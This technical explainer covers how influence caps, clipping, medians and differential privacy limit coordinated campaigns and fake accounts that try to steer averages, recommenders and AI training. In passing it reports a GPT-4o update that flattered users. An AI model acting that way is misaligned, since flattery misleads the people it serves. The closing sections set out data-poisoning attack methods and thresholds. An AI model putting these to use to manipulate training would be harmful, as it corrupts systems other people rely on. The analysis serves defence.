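# How influence caps weaken against coalitions and organized groups

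## Influence caps, coalitions and fake accounts: the basic ideas

An influence cap limits how much one participant's input can change a shared result. The result may be a video's public score, a written rule, or the behaviour of an AI model that learns from its users. Designers usually prove such a limit for one participant acting alone. Groups are harder to limit because a thousand people who push the same way can each stay under the cap and still change the result a lot. One person with a thousand accounts can do the same.

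A *participant* is a human being, and an *account* is the unit the system counts. One participant may hold several accounts.

### How many people come to shape one model

The simplest channel is the rating. A company that trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning has the model write responses, scores them with a reward signal, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI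 described no campaign behind the clicks, and ordinary users' preference for agreeable answers was enough to have this effect.

Such a loop can run quickly. The coding-tool company Cursor described a pipeline that turns users' interactions with its model Composer into training signal and produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, every five hours.

Other systems, such as those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses and picks the better one, a reward model learns from many such choices to score any response, and the chatbot learns to give responses that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard way of fitting the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability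 that people prefer it to the other responses. Each comparison therefore works as a vote, even if the company didn't intend it to.

People can also vote on rules directly. Constitutional AI is a training method that replaces many individual labels with a short list of written principles. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that writing the list is a collective choice, since someone has to decide whose principles to include and which principle takes priority when two conflict.

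### The running example

Suppose a company asks 100,000 accounts how readily its shared assistant should offer opinions on contested questions. Each account gives one number from −1 (never) to 1 (freely), and the system uses the average. A *campaign*, meaning an organized effort to steer the shared model, controls 1,000 of the accounts. These may belong to real supporters, be fake, or be a mix of both.

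Those 1,000 accounts form a *coalition*, a set of participants or accounts whose inputs are coordinated. Its size is k out of n, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or one percent. Training a language model is much more complicated than averaging single numbers, but the training method described below also averages contributions at every step, so more of the arithmetic applies than one might expect.

### Why some of them misreport

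A user whose honest answer is 0.2 and who expects the average to land near −0.1 has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Reporting 0.2 pulls the average slightly towards the user's view, but reporting 1 pulls it further in the same direction without penalty.

Preference learning also gives people reasons to misreport. Social choice theorists have long known that Borda count gives voters such reasons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that the same reasons apply to annotators who train a reward model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that a single strategic labeler can make the result of one published method for learning from people with diverse preferences almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and gains a large influence over the model's final behaviour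 by overstating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. They did not measure this theoretical worst case in a deployed system, but nothing in the method rules it out.

Whoever collects feedback can steer the result even when every participant is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulates an organization in which 104 people each judge the safety of three chatbot responses. Everyone answers truthfully, but the collector uses their past judgments to decide who judges which response, while keeping everyone's workload the same. In one split of the data, this raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 15.64% to 72.37%. In another, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the material. An influence cap does not prevent this, because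 it limits the participants and leaves the collector free to choose who judges what.

### What a cap limits, and per what

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if discarding any one voter's input, whatever that input was, changes each score by at most L. F malicious voters can therefore shift a score by at most F times L. The designer controls L, but the attacker controls F and can raise this limit by adding more voters.

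A plain average does not always meet this definition. If voters may enter any number, a single voter can move the average by any amount, and if only one person has scored an item, that person's score is the average. The running example avoids both problems because scores are limited to between −1 and 1 and all 100,000 accounts answer. If one account changes or withdraws its answer, the average moves by at most 2/100,000, or 0.00002.

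Caps can differ between contributors. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the scoring pipeline for the collaborative platform Tournesol, assigns each contributor a voting right and makes the contributor's maximum influence proportional to it. An operator with doubts about an account could halve its maximum influence by giving it half a voting right.

The harder choice is whether a cap applies to an example (a single rating or piece of text), an account, or a person. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of Enron emails in which the median sender had two messages and the most prolific had 5,049. A cap per email leaves that one sender with 5,049 separately capped contributions. Published privacy guarantees often apply to single examples. The guarantee for *VaultGemma*, an open language model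 from Google DeepMind, applies to each sequence of text, so it bounds the effect of one passage, but bounding the combined effect of one author's passages requires further calculation.

A cap per account limits the combined influence of everything submitted under one name. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) begin by limiting how many examples each user may contribute and discarding the rest. They call the result "user-level", but a user in a dataset is an identifier, and the method does not check how many identifiers one person holds. The other dataset that Chua and colleagues used had a similar problem. It contained book summaries without the authors' names, so they treated each book as a unit, and a novelist with ten books would count ten times. A person with ten accounts has the same advantage. To turn a cap per account into a cap per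 person, an operator needs *proof of personhood*, a method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account.

### Clipping, noise and differential privacy

*Clipping* means reducing any contribution larger than a fixed limit C to C. In the running example, C is 1, so an account that submits 50 counts as 1.

In model training, the contribution is a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each of the model's parameters. One method that Chua and colleagues tested begins each training step by drawing a random batch of users. For each user, it averages the gradients from several of their records, so that each user contributes one gradient. If that gradient is longer than C, the method scales it down to length C. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise, divides by the number of users in the batch, and updates the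 model with the result.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, C, without changing its direction. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1. Two gradients clipped to this length cancel out if they point in opposite directions, but no step in the procedure limits how many can point the same way, so a thousand that do add up to a length of 1,000.

The noise has a different job. The method sets its scale in proportion to C, the most that any user can contribute, so that an observer of the finished model can hardly tell whether a given user took part. *Differential privacy* is the exact version of this idea: a guarantee, with parameters ε and δ, that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the outputs. Write A for the randomized training procedure, D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one unit, and S for any set of possible outcomes. The procedure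 is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The factor e^ε limits how much one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance for rare failures of that limit. Suppose the probability that the assistant volunteers opinions about elections is 10% without one particular user's data. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding that user's data can raise the probability to about 11% at most. With ε = 2, the maximum is about 74%.

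That second figure matters because Google DeepMind states VaultGemma's guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real effect of one text sequence is almost certainly far below that limit. But a value of ε that privacy engineers find respectable can still be a loose limit on influence, so anyone who uses a privacy guarantee as an influence cap should do this calculation first.

Allouah and colleagues show that any L-Lipschitz resilient rule becomes ε-differentially private once the operator adds noise in proportion to L, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak). In the running example, with L = 0.00002 and ε = 0.1, noise on a scale of 0.0002 is enough. Nobody would notice it in the assistant's behaviour, and it hides any single account. It hides 1,000 accounts much less well, because when k records change instead of one, only a weaker guarantee holds, called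 *group privacy*.

### Rules under which lying hardly pays

A cap limits what a participant can do, but a rule also affects what a participant has reason to do. A rule is *strategyproof* if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The average is not strategyproof, as the earlier example of the user who turned 0.2 into 1 shows.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, a strictly strategyproof RLHF method with m labelers achieves no more than 1/m of the best possible average satisfaction. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve most labelers badly.

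So designers often settle for the approximate form, in which lying gains at most a small amount. A rule is ε-strategyproof if, for every participant and every possible lie,

expected satisfaction from the truth ≥ expected satisfaction from the lie − ε.

This ε measures satisfaction, whereas the ε of differential privacy measures a change in probabilities, but the two are closely related. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2018) explains the connection when δ is zero and satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. Under differential privacy, lying can multiply a person's expected satisfaction by at most e^ε. For ε up to 1, e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε. Since satisfaction never exceeds 1, the person gains at most 2ε by lying.

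The running example shows the same thing without any noise. The user who reports 1 instead of 0.2 moves the average by 0.8/100,000, or 0.000008. If satisfaction falls one-for-one with the distance between the average and the user's preferred value, no single account can gain more than 0.00002 in satisfaction by lying, so hardly anyone would bother.

Pai and Roth acknowledge that if no single report matters much, every report is nearly optimal, even a careless or random one. The rule gives people almost no reason to lie, but also almost none to make sure their reports are accurate. A campaign, however, can combine 1,000 small effects, and the total may be large enough to make lying worthwhile. A rule that also removes the campaign's motive to lie is *group strategyproof*, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that its members gain.

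### Strangers, supporters and a single owner

Now suppose that 1,000 accounts in the running example all enter 1. There are at least three quite different stories behind those identical numbers.

The accounts may belong to 1,000 strangers who have never spoken to each other and just want an assistant with opinions. In that case they are not a coalition and every report is true, but the outcome can still be bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and honestly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, and the students who need it lose out. Nobody cheated in this example, so if something went wrong, the problem is who took part and how the system combined their answers.

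Perhaps an association wrote to its members and asked them to enter 1. The members are real people who coordinate. A member whose honest answer is 0.4 may enter 1 out of loyalty, so some of the input is false, but each member uses only their own share of influence. Petitions and political parties work in much the same way, and most people regard them as legitimate.

One firm might instead have opened all 1,000 accounts. These would be *Sybil accounts*, which a single party controls and presents as different people. Each account obeys the cap of 0.00002, but together they give the firm a thousand people's worth of influence, so the cap fails completely as a limit per person. The trade in fake accounts is large. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion in two years.

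The submitted numbers are the same in all three stories, so the average is too, as is the result of any other rule that uses only those numbers. Telling the stories apart takes outside information. Proof of personhood would expose the firm, but the association's members and the strangers would all pass. A *correlation discount*, a rule that gives less weight to input from people who appear linked or who tend to agree, might catch the firm and the association, but it might also penalize strangers who merely hold the same view.

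A real campaign can mix the types, with, say, 400 sincere supporters and 600 fake accounts. The operator first needs to know the *critical mass*, which is the smallest share of the data that a coalition must control to reach its goal. It depends on the goal as much as on the cap, because raising an average from just below zero to just above it takes far fewer accounts than raising it to 0.5.

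## Calculating how far many capped accounts can move an average or a median

One account can move the average in the running example by at most 2/100,000, but the effects of many accounts add up. If k of the n accounts change their answers, the average moves by at most 2k/n, which is 0.02 for the campaign's 1,000 accounts.

The campaign reaches that maximum only if all its accounts would otherwise have entered −1 and now enter 1. If its supporters would have answered like everyone else, at about −0.1, each adds 1.1 to the total by entering 1, and a thousand of them move the average by 0.011. A thousand fake accounts entering 1 have the same effect. If the 99,000 honest accounts average −0.1, the fakes raise the average from −0.1 to −0.089.

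The same calculation also gives the share of accounts a campaign needs to move the average to a target t. If the honest accounts average m and the campaign's accounts all enter 1, that share is (t − m)/(1 − m). With m = −0.1, the campaign needs just over 9% of the accounts to bring the average above zero and about 55% to bring it to 0.5.

### Why honest differences cancel and coordinated input does not

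A shift of 0.02 is large compared with chance variation, though small on a scale two units long. Answers between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, reached when half the people answer −1 and half answer 1. The average of n independent answers therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n, or about 0.003 here, and the campaign's maximum shift is about six times that.

Honest people fall both above and below the average, so most of their deviations cancel. A hundred thousand independent deviations of size 1 typically leave a total of about 316, the square root of 100,000. The campaign's accounts all push in the same direction, so their effects add up, and a thousand of them can change the total by 2,000. About 160 coordinated accounts can match the chance variation of all 100,000 people.

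A larger user base helps only if the campaign does not grow with it. Among ten million accounts, the chance variation in the average shrinks to 0.0003. A campaign of 1,000 accounts moves the average by at most 0.0002, which is less than the chance variation, but a campaign that still controls one percent of accounts moves it by up to 0.02, as before.

The standard deviation of the average is 0.003 only if honest people answer independently, and they probably don't, because they read the same news and react to the same scandals. If the correlation between any two people's answers is only 0.0001, the standard deviation rises to about 0.01. So 2k/n is still a valid limit on how far a campaign can move the average, but an operator who sees the average jump by 0.02 can't conclude that there was a campaign.

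### The same sum in model training

In training, clipping limits the length of each account's gradient but not its direction. If k of the B accounts in a batch submit gradients of the full length C in the same direction, they contribute kC/B to that step's update. If they would otherwise have submitted the opposite gradients, the update changes by 2kC/B. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) derives a limit of this kind for batches in which at most K examples differ, and proves that it is tight if the differing gradients can reach the clipping length in the same direction.

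Suppose each step averages the gradients of 1,000 accounts drawn at random. A campaign with one percent of all accounts has about ten in the batch, and together they contribute up to 0.01C to the average. If the honest gradients differ from each other at random, their differences leave noise of about 0.03C, so the campaign's push is smaller than the noise in a single step. But the campaign pushes the same way at every step, while the noise changes direction at random. The two totals are about equal after ten steps. After 1,000 steps, the campaign's pushes add up to 10C and the noise to about 1C.

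That is an upper limit on the push, not a prediction of what the model will do. As the model moves away from what honest users want, their gradients start to align and counteract the push. But a small change in the parameters can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour.

The limit kC/B also assumes that every account has equal weight. In federated learning, each client (a hospital, say) trains on its own data and sends only an update to a central server, which often gives more weight to clients with more data. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) weights all clients equally instead, because size weighting would let a large client contribute more than C. If an operator does use unequal weights, the coalition's share of the total weight replaces k/B in the formula.

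An influence cap needs the server to do the clipping, because a hostile client can skip it. The paper treats client and server clipping as equivalent because the arithmetic is identical, but this is true only for honest clients.

Clipping ignores direction, so a server may need to check direction separately. *Thermo-FL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models across many small devices, rejects updates that are unusually long or point too far from a reference direction, then clips the rest. This stops an attacker who merely reverses an honest update. A more careful campaign can submit updates that pass both tests, and the paper's limit on how far they can move each parameter is the clipping threshold times the hostile accounts' weight, which is again kC/B. The direction check probably also rejects some honest updates, because users with unusual needs send updates that point away from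 the majority's.

### The median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. It depends on how many answers lie on each side and ignores how far away they are, so a campaign gains nothing by exaggerating once its accounts are on the right side. (What this does to the incentive to lie is a matter for a later section.)

Suppose the campaign has grown to 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts and all of them enter 1. They fill the top 10,000 positions. The median is the answer in position 50,000, which is now the 50,000th of the 90,000 honest answers, or roughly their 56th percentile. If the campaign enters −1 instead, it fills the bottom positions and the median falls to the 40,000th honest answer, at about the 44th percentile. In general, if the campaign holds a share a = k/n of the accounts, the median stays between these two quantiles of the honest answers:

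(0.5 − a)/(1 − a) and 0.5/(1 − a).

For the original campaign of one percent, that means between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles.

An operator sees only the mixture of honest and hostile answers, but can work backward from it to a range for the honest median. If at most 10% of the accounts are hostile, the honest median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of all the answers received. If those two values are close together, the campaign can't have moved the median far.

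But they may be far apart. The table compares two populations. In the first, honest opinion forms a bell curve around −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the second, 50.4% of the honest accounts enter −0.8 and the rest enter 0.8. The campaign's accounts always enter 1.

| Honest opinion | Campaign's share | Average moves by | Median moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1% | 0.011 | 0.003 |
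| One cluster | 10% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Two camps | 1% | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Two camps | 10% | 0.10 | 1.6 |

When the honest answers form one cluster, the median moves about a quarter as far as the average. Many honest answers lie close to the middle, so a small shift in rank changes the median's value only slightly.

When honest accounts split into two camps of nearly equal size, a campaign with one percent of all accounts can move the median from one camp to the other. Of the 99,000 honest accounts, 49,900 enter −0.8 and 49,100 enter 0.8, so the median is −0.8. If the campaign's 1,000 accounts also enter 0.8, that side grows to 50,100 and the median becomes 0.8. The quantile limit still holds because the result stays between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of honest opinion, but the whole gap between the camps lies within that range. The running example covers contested questions, where this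 kind of split is most likely, so I would not call the median the safer choice there without looking at the data first.

### Why the limit fails at one half

As the campaign's share approaches one half, the upper quantile 0.5/(1 − a) approaches 1, which is the highest honest answer. Beyond one half, the campaign holds the middle position and can set the median to any value the system accepts. Statisticians use the term *breakdown point* for the smallest hostile share that can push a result arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is one half, whereas a single account can push an unclipped average arbitrarily far.

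The clipped average does not jump suddenly, as the median does, when a coalition gains a majority. If 51% of the accounts enter 1 and the honest ones average −0.1, the average is 0.46 and the median is 1. The average is badly wrong, but the honest accounts still affect it.

The one-half threshold applies to the people who answer a given question, and on many platforms most people answer very few. Allouah and colleagues ran a simulation with 150 voters and 300 items in which honest voters scored about 8% of the items and malicious voters scored all of them. Fifteen malicious voters, a tenth of the electorate, would then outnumber the roughly 11 honest voters who score a typical item. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single malicious voter can set its median. The paper proves that the median, like the average, is not L-Lipschitz resilient for such reasons, meaning that no fixed L limits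 the effect of one voter in every situation.

Some training systems set the cap itself on the assumption that more than half of the clients are honest. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median length of all submitted updates as its clipping threshold, so a hostile majority could raise its own cap. The paper then shrinks any update above that threshold to the length of the shortest one submitted, so a single client that submits an almost empty update could reduce every update of above-median length to almost nothing, including the honest ones. A value of C fixed in advance avoids both problems, but it can't adapt during training.

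### Tournesol's regularized median

The Tournesol platform turns volunteers' comparisons of YouTube videos into public recommendations. It has the problem of items that few people have scored. Its original algorithm, set out in *Tournesol* (2021), computed each contributor's scores and the shared scores together by minimizing a single loss function. The later pipeline, Solidago, works in separate steps. It estimates how much to trust each account, learns each user's scores, assigns voting rights, puts the scores on a common scale and then aggregates them.

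For the aggregation, Allouah and colleagues devised a *quadratically regularized median*. If θᵢ is the score from voter i, the result is the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|.

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. A physical picture helps to explain it, and *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) uses the picture for a version of the median that works on lists of numbers. Each voter pulls the result towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away it is, and the result settles where the forces balance. The extra term z²/(2L) acts like a spring that pulls the result back to zero, with a force of z/L. The forces balance when

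z = L × (number of voters above z − number of voters below z),

unless the result first runs into some voter's own score and stops there.

With L = 0.1, a lone voter who gives a video a score of 50 moves its overall score from 0 to 0.1. Three such voters move it to 0.3. Each new voter adds a force of at most 1, and the spring balances that force with a shift of at most L, so k new accounts move the overall score by at most kL. If k existing voters switch from below the overall score to above it, each changes the force by 2, so the limit is 2kL. When accounts have different voting rights, their total voting rights replace k.

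The limit does not depend on n, so it is useful for a video with three scores, where the ordinary median provides no guarantee. It does not constrain a large coalition. With L = 0.1, the limit for the campaign of 1,000 accounts is 100, on a scale that ends at 1. In the example with two camps, the regularized median would still jump from −0.8 to 0.8.

A much smaller L does prevent the jump. With L = 0.00002, the campaign moves the result for the same two camps from −0.016 to 0.004. That move of 0.02 equals the 2k/n limit for the clipped average. But the spring now distorts honest results. In the population with one cluster, it pulls the honest median from −0.1 to about −0.089, which is as far as the campaign would have moved the average.

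Allouah and colleagues found the same tension in their full algorithm, Mehestan, which also corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. The number of voters their proof requires to recover a unanimous opinion grows in proportion to 1/L. For four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with L = 0.1, the formula gives 1,280 voters per item. In their simulation, though, L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and the version with no limit did poorly once malicious voters joined.

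They also built an average with this kind of limit for cases where nobody knows the range of honest answers in advance. It clips every answer to an interval around the regularized median and widens the interval as more people vote. With 100,000 accounts and honest answers between −1 and 1, it returns the exact average whenever L is at least 0.00008.

### What Tournesol runs now

*Tournesol* (2022; retitled *Solidago* in its 2024 version) calculates the limit's effect on a video that nobody else has scored. Two users with full voting rights can raise the video's score to 0.2, which the site displays as 19.6 out of 100, just below the recommendation threshold of 20. By the same conversion, three users could reach about 29. Two colluding users therefore can't get the video recommended, but three might, unless the system gives them less than full voting rights.

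Tournesol is still active and updated its browser extension in May 2026. It distributes its pipeline as an open-source package, *Solidago*, but the current default rule differs from the one in the papers. As of June 2026, Tournesol's *Pipeline* documentation lists a regularized 0.2 quantile with L = 0.1 instead of the median. The score now settles near the value that a fifth of the voters fall below, so a video needs the approval of most of its voters to score well.

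On videos with many votes, this makes it harder for a coalition to raise the result than to lower it. A campaign with 10% of the voting rights can raise the result only from the 20th to the 22nd percentile of honest scores, but it can lower it to the 11th. Without the spring, a campaign would need 80% of the voting rights to raise the result as far as it liked, but only 20% to lower it as far as it liked. This asymmetry is reasonable for a recommender, where promoting a bad video probably does more harm than overlooking a good one. It would be a poor choice for the assistant in the running example, because both directions matter equally there.

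The documented defaults apply L = 0.1 separately in the final aggregation and in each of three earlier steps that rescale and shift users' scores. An account can therefore affect a video's score both by voting on it and by changing how the system adjusts other users' scores. The 2024 version of the paper offers no guarantee that limits an account's total effect across the whole pipeline. Mehestan alone has such a guarantee, which Allouah and colleagues obtained by giving each of its robust aggregation steps a limit of L/7, so that one voter's combined effect stays within L.

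## Calculating what a privacy guarantee promises against a group

The limits on averages and medians came from adding up what each account can contribute. That approach doesn't work for the behaviour of a trained language model, because nobody can write down how the behaviour depends on each gradient. Differential privacy can still provide a limit, because its guarantee covers the probability of any outcome, even one as messy as "the assistant volunteers opinions about elections". Anyone who knows ε and δ for one record can calculate the limit for k records without knowing how the model works.

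### Changing one record at a time

Call the honest dataset D₀, and suppose that a coalition changes k of its records one after another, which produces the datasets D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Neighbours in this chain differ in one record, so the definition of differential privacy applies to each step. Applying it twice gives

Pr(A(D₂) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D₁) ∈ S) + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(A(D₀) ∈ S) + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

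and applying it k times gives

Pr(A(Dₖ) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · Pr(A(D₀) ∈ S) + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

The ε for one record has become kε. The series multiplying δ sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), the form given in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes a simpler and looser version by the computer scientist Salil Vadhan, in which δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ.

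The δ term grows roughly exponentially with the number of records. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, Vadhan's version of the term is 0.66 for eleven records and 1.95 for twelve. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality rules nothing out from twelve records on. The exact sum doesn't pass 1 until fifteen records.

A guarantee with δ = 0 weakens more gradually. With ε = 1, twelve records can multiply a probability by up to e^12, or about 163,000. This bound gives no protection against an outcome that already happens one time in ten, but it still limits a one-in-a-billion outcome to about one in 6,000. A δ of one in a million removes the protection for rare outcomes as well.

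The count k also depends on the guarantee's definition of a changed record. As Jiang and colleagues explain, some definitions cover replacing a record, while others cover only adding or removing one. Under the second kind, changing an answer takes one removal and one addition, so 1,000 supporters who change their answers give k = 2,000, while 1,000 new fake accounts give k = 1,000.

### The most a coalition can gain by lying

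Suppose δ is zero and a coalition member's satisfaction with the outcome runs from 0 to 1. The same chain of steps applies to expected satisfaction, so k members who switch from lying to telling the truth can shrink it by at most a factor of e^(kε):

expected satisfaction from the truth ≥ e^(−kε) · expected satisfaction from the joint lie.

Satisfaction from the lie is at most 1, so the gain from lying is at most 1 − e^(−kε), which is close to kε when kε is small. The table uses ε = 0.01, a very strict guarantee by machine learning standards.

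| Coalition size k | kε | Factor e^(kε) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 3 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 | almost 1 |

The privacy guarantee leaves a group of ten people little reason to conspire, but it does not rule out that a group of a thousand could turn the worst possible outcome into the best by lying.

Dissatisfaction (1 minus satisfaction) also runs from 0 to 1, so it can change by at most the same factor, e^(kε). Combining the two constraints lowers the limit on the gain to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1), which is 0.05 for ten members, 0.46 for a hundred, and still almost 1 for a thousand.

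Pai and Roth give the limit for a coalition of k members as 2kε, provided k is much smaller than 1/ε. They describe this as automatic robustness to collusion, which strategyproof rules generally lack. With ε = 0.01, their limit is 0.2 for ten members and reaches 1 at fifty, where the exact formula still gives 0.39. The robustness therefore holds for a handful of colluders but not for a large campaign.

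The guarantee also applies when the satisfaction belongs to someone other than a coalition member, such as a sponsor who pays the members and never appears in the data, or a firm that owns all k accounts. It therefore still limits one person with many accounts, provided the operator has some idea of how many.

An operator can also choose a limit g on a coalition's gain and solve for ε. For a coalition of size k, ε must be at most −ln(1 − g)/k. With 1,000 accounts and a limit of 0.1, that is about 0.0001. In the running example, this guarantee needs Laplace noise with a scale of about 0.19, which would typically throw the average off by about a quarter of a point. The campaign itself can move the average by only 0.02, so the noise needed to hide it would distort the average far more than the campaign could.

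Conversely, with the mild noise suggested earlier (ε = 0.1, on a scale of 0.0002), kε is 100 for the campaign, so the privacy guarantee gives no useful limit, yet the average still can't move by more than 0.02. Differential privacy measures how easily an observer could tell that the campaign took part, and a shift of 0.02 is easy to detect because it is a hundred times the noise scale. The operator mostly cares how far the result moved, so a direct limit on that movement is better where one exists. The privacy calculation is for systems too complicated to have a direct limit.

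### When every answer is nearly as good as the truth

A rule that leaves almost nothing to gain from lying also makes every other report nearly as good as the truth. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) raise this objection in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. They also give an example, about a monopolist setting a price, in which lying is the best strategy whatever the others do. The lie gains very little, but a participant who cares about small gains would tell it, and the result can be bad if everyone does.

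Chen, Chong and colleagues add in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2012) that people may lie to keep their views private, since they gain almost nothing by being honest.

Nissim and colleagues answer their own objection with a lottery. Suppose a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each person will attend whichever of the two they prefer. Someone may help their first choice get funded by falsely ranking their second choice last. In the proposed scheme, the government usually picks a pair by a differentially private rule that favours pairs with high total satisfaction. Occasionally, it instead draws a pair at random and sends each person to the programme in that pair that they *said* they preferred. A person who lied may then end up in the programme they like less.

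The truth becomes strictly better if the risk outweighs the tiny gain from lying:

q · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

Here q is the probability of the occasional random draw, p is the smallest chance that this draw lands on an option where the lie matters, and γ is how much the liar then loses. As the number of participants n grows, both ε and q can shrink, and the expected loss relative to the best possible choice falls roughly as the square root of (ln n)/n.

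The condition covers only one liar. A coalition of k people can gain up to 2kε (while kε stays below 1), so the penalty and the share of decisions that ignore everyone's views both have to be k times as large. The penalty also deters only liars who have to live with the consequences. If the company in the running example occasionally gave each account the setting it had asked for, a real user who exaggerated would be stuck with an annoyingly opinionated assistant. Someone running a fake account would lose nothing, because nobody uses that account's assistant.

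The lottery is sometimes unnecessary, as in a majority vote between two options with random noise added to the count. For any given draw of the noise, a lie either leaves the winner unchanged or elects the option the voter likes less. Such a vote can be both exactly truthful and differentially private. Chen and colleagues prove that a version of it remains truthful for people who also care what the result reveals about them, if ε is small enough.

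### Poisoning a differentially private model

Data poisoning means changing training data to steer the resulting model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on such attacks from group privacy. The attacker knows the whole training set, the learning method and the kind of noise it uses, but not the particular noise it will draw. The attacker may change up to k items and wants to minimize some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model.

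If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, then

expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · expected cost on clean data.

The same inequality implies that the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε items, rounded up, to divide the cost by τ. With ε = 0.1, that is 7 items to halve the cost and 24 to cut it to a tenth. With ε = 0.01, the numbers are 70 and 231. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset helps only indirectly, by making a small ε possible without ruining the model.

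Some attackers want to do damage instead of reaching a target, for instance by making a model's predictions as bad as possible. Ma and colleagues represent this damage as a negative cost and prove that an attacker who changes k items can multiply the expected damage by at most e^(kε).

With δ = 0 the cost can never reach zero, however many items the attacker changes. A positive δ removes that protection. For costs between 0 and a maximum C̄, the limit becomes

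e^(−kε) · (J + C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)) − C̄δ/(e^ε − 1),

where J is the expected cost on clean data, and this expression does fall to zero at a finite k. If the clean model is as far from the attacker's goal as the scale allows and δ is one in a million, that happens at 15 items for ε = 1 and at 116 for ε = 0.1. These are the points where the guarantee runs out. They don't show that 15 items would be enough for a successful attack.

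To see what attackers can do in practice, Ma and colleagues attacked two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and ridge regression, under two methods of adding noise. One method perturbs the function that training minimizes, and the other perturbs the finished model. The attack first selects k promising items, then adjusts them by gradient descent, keeping them within the normal range of the data so that they don't stand out. The most effective version generally selected items by solving a relaxed problem, in which the attacker could change everything but incurred a penalty for changes, and picking the items that changed most.

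In an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing 10 points achieved little. When the attacker aimed for a particular model, its loss (lower is better for the attacker) was still 3.43 after 10 changes, compared with 1.20 when it could change every point. The attacks steadily improved as the number of changes rose from 20 to 100.

Two experiments used real data. In one, a model learned to recognize spinal abnormalities from the data of 310 patients, again with ε = 0.1, and the attacker wanted it to label ten similar abnormal patients as normal. The attack pushed the average error on those false labels below 0.69, the value that random guessing gives, under both kinds of noise. In the other, a model predicted the quality of 1,598 wines with ε = 1. The attacker substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines by changing the records of 100 wines, about 6% of the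 data.

In all of these comparisons, the attacks did less than the theory allows. With ε = 0.1 and 100 changed items, the formula lets the cost fall to e^(−10), or 0.005%, of its clean value, and no attack came near that. Ma and colleagues suggest that analyzing a specific learning method might give a tighter limit, since this one relies only on the method's privacy, or that better attacks might exist. The second possibility is a good reason not to count the gap as a safety margin. The attacks also came closer to the limit as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and companies that train large models usually choose values above 0.5.

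### How fast the guarantee weakens in model training

The guarantee weakens linearly with group size when privacy is measured by ε, but engineers also use other units. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) collects the conversions, which hold for any procedure that meets the relevant guarantee.

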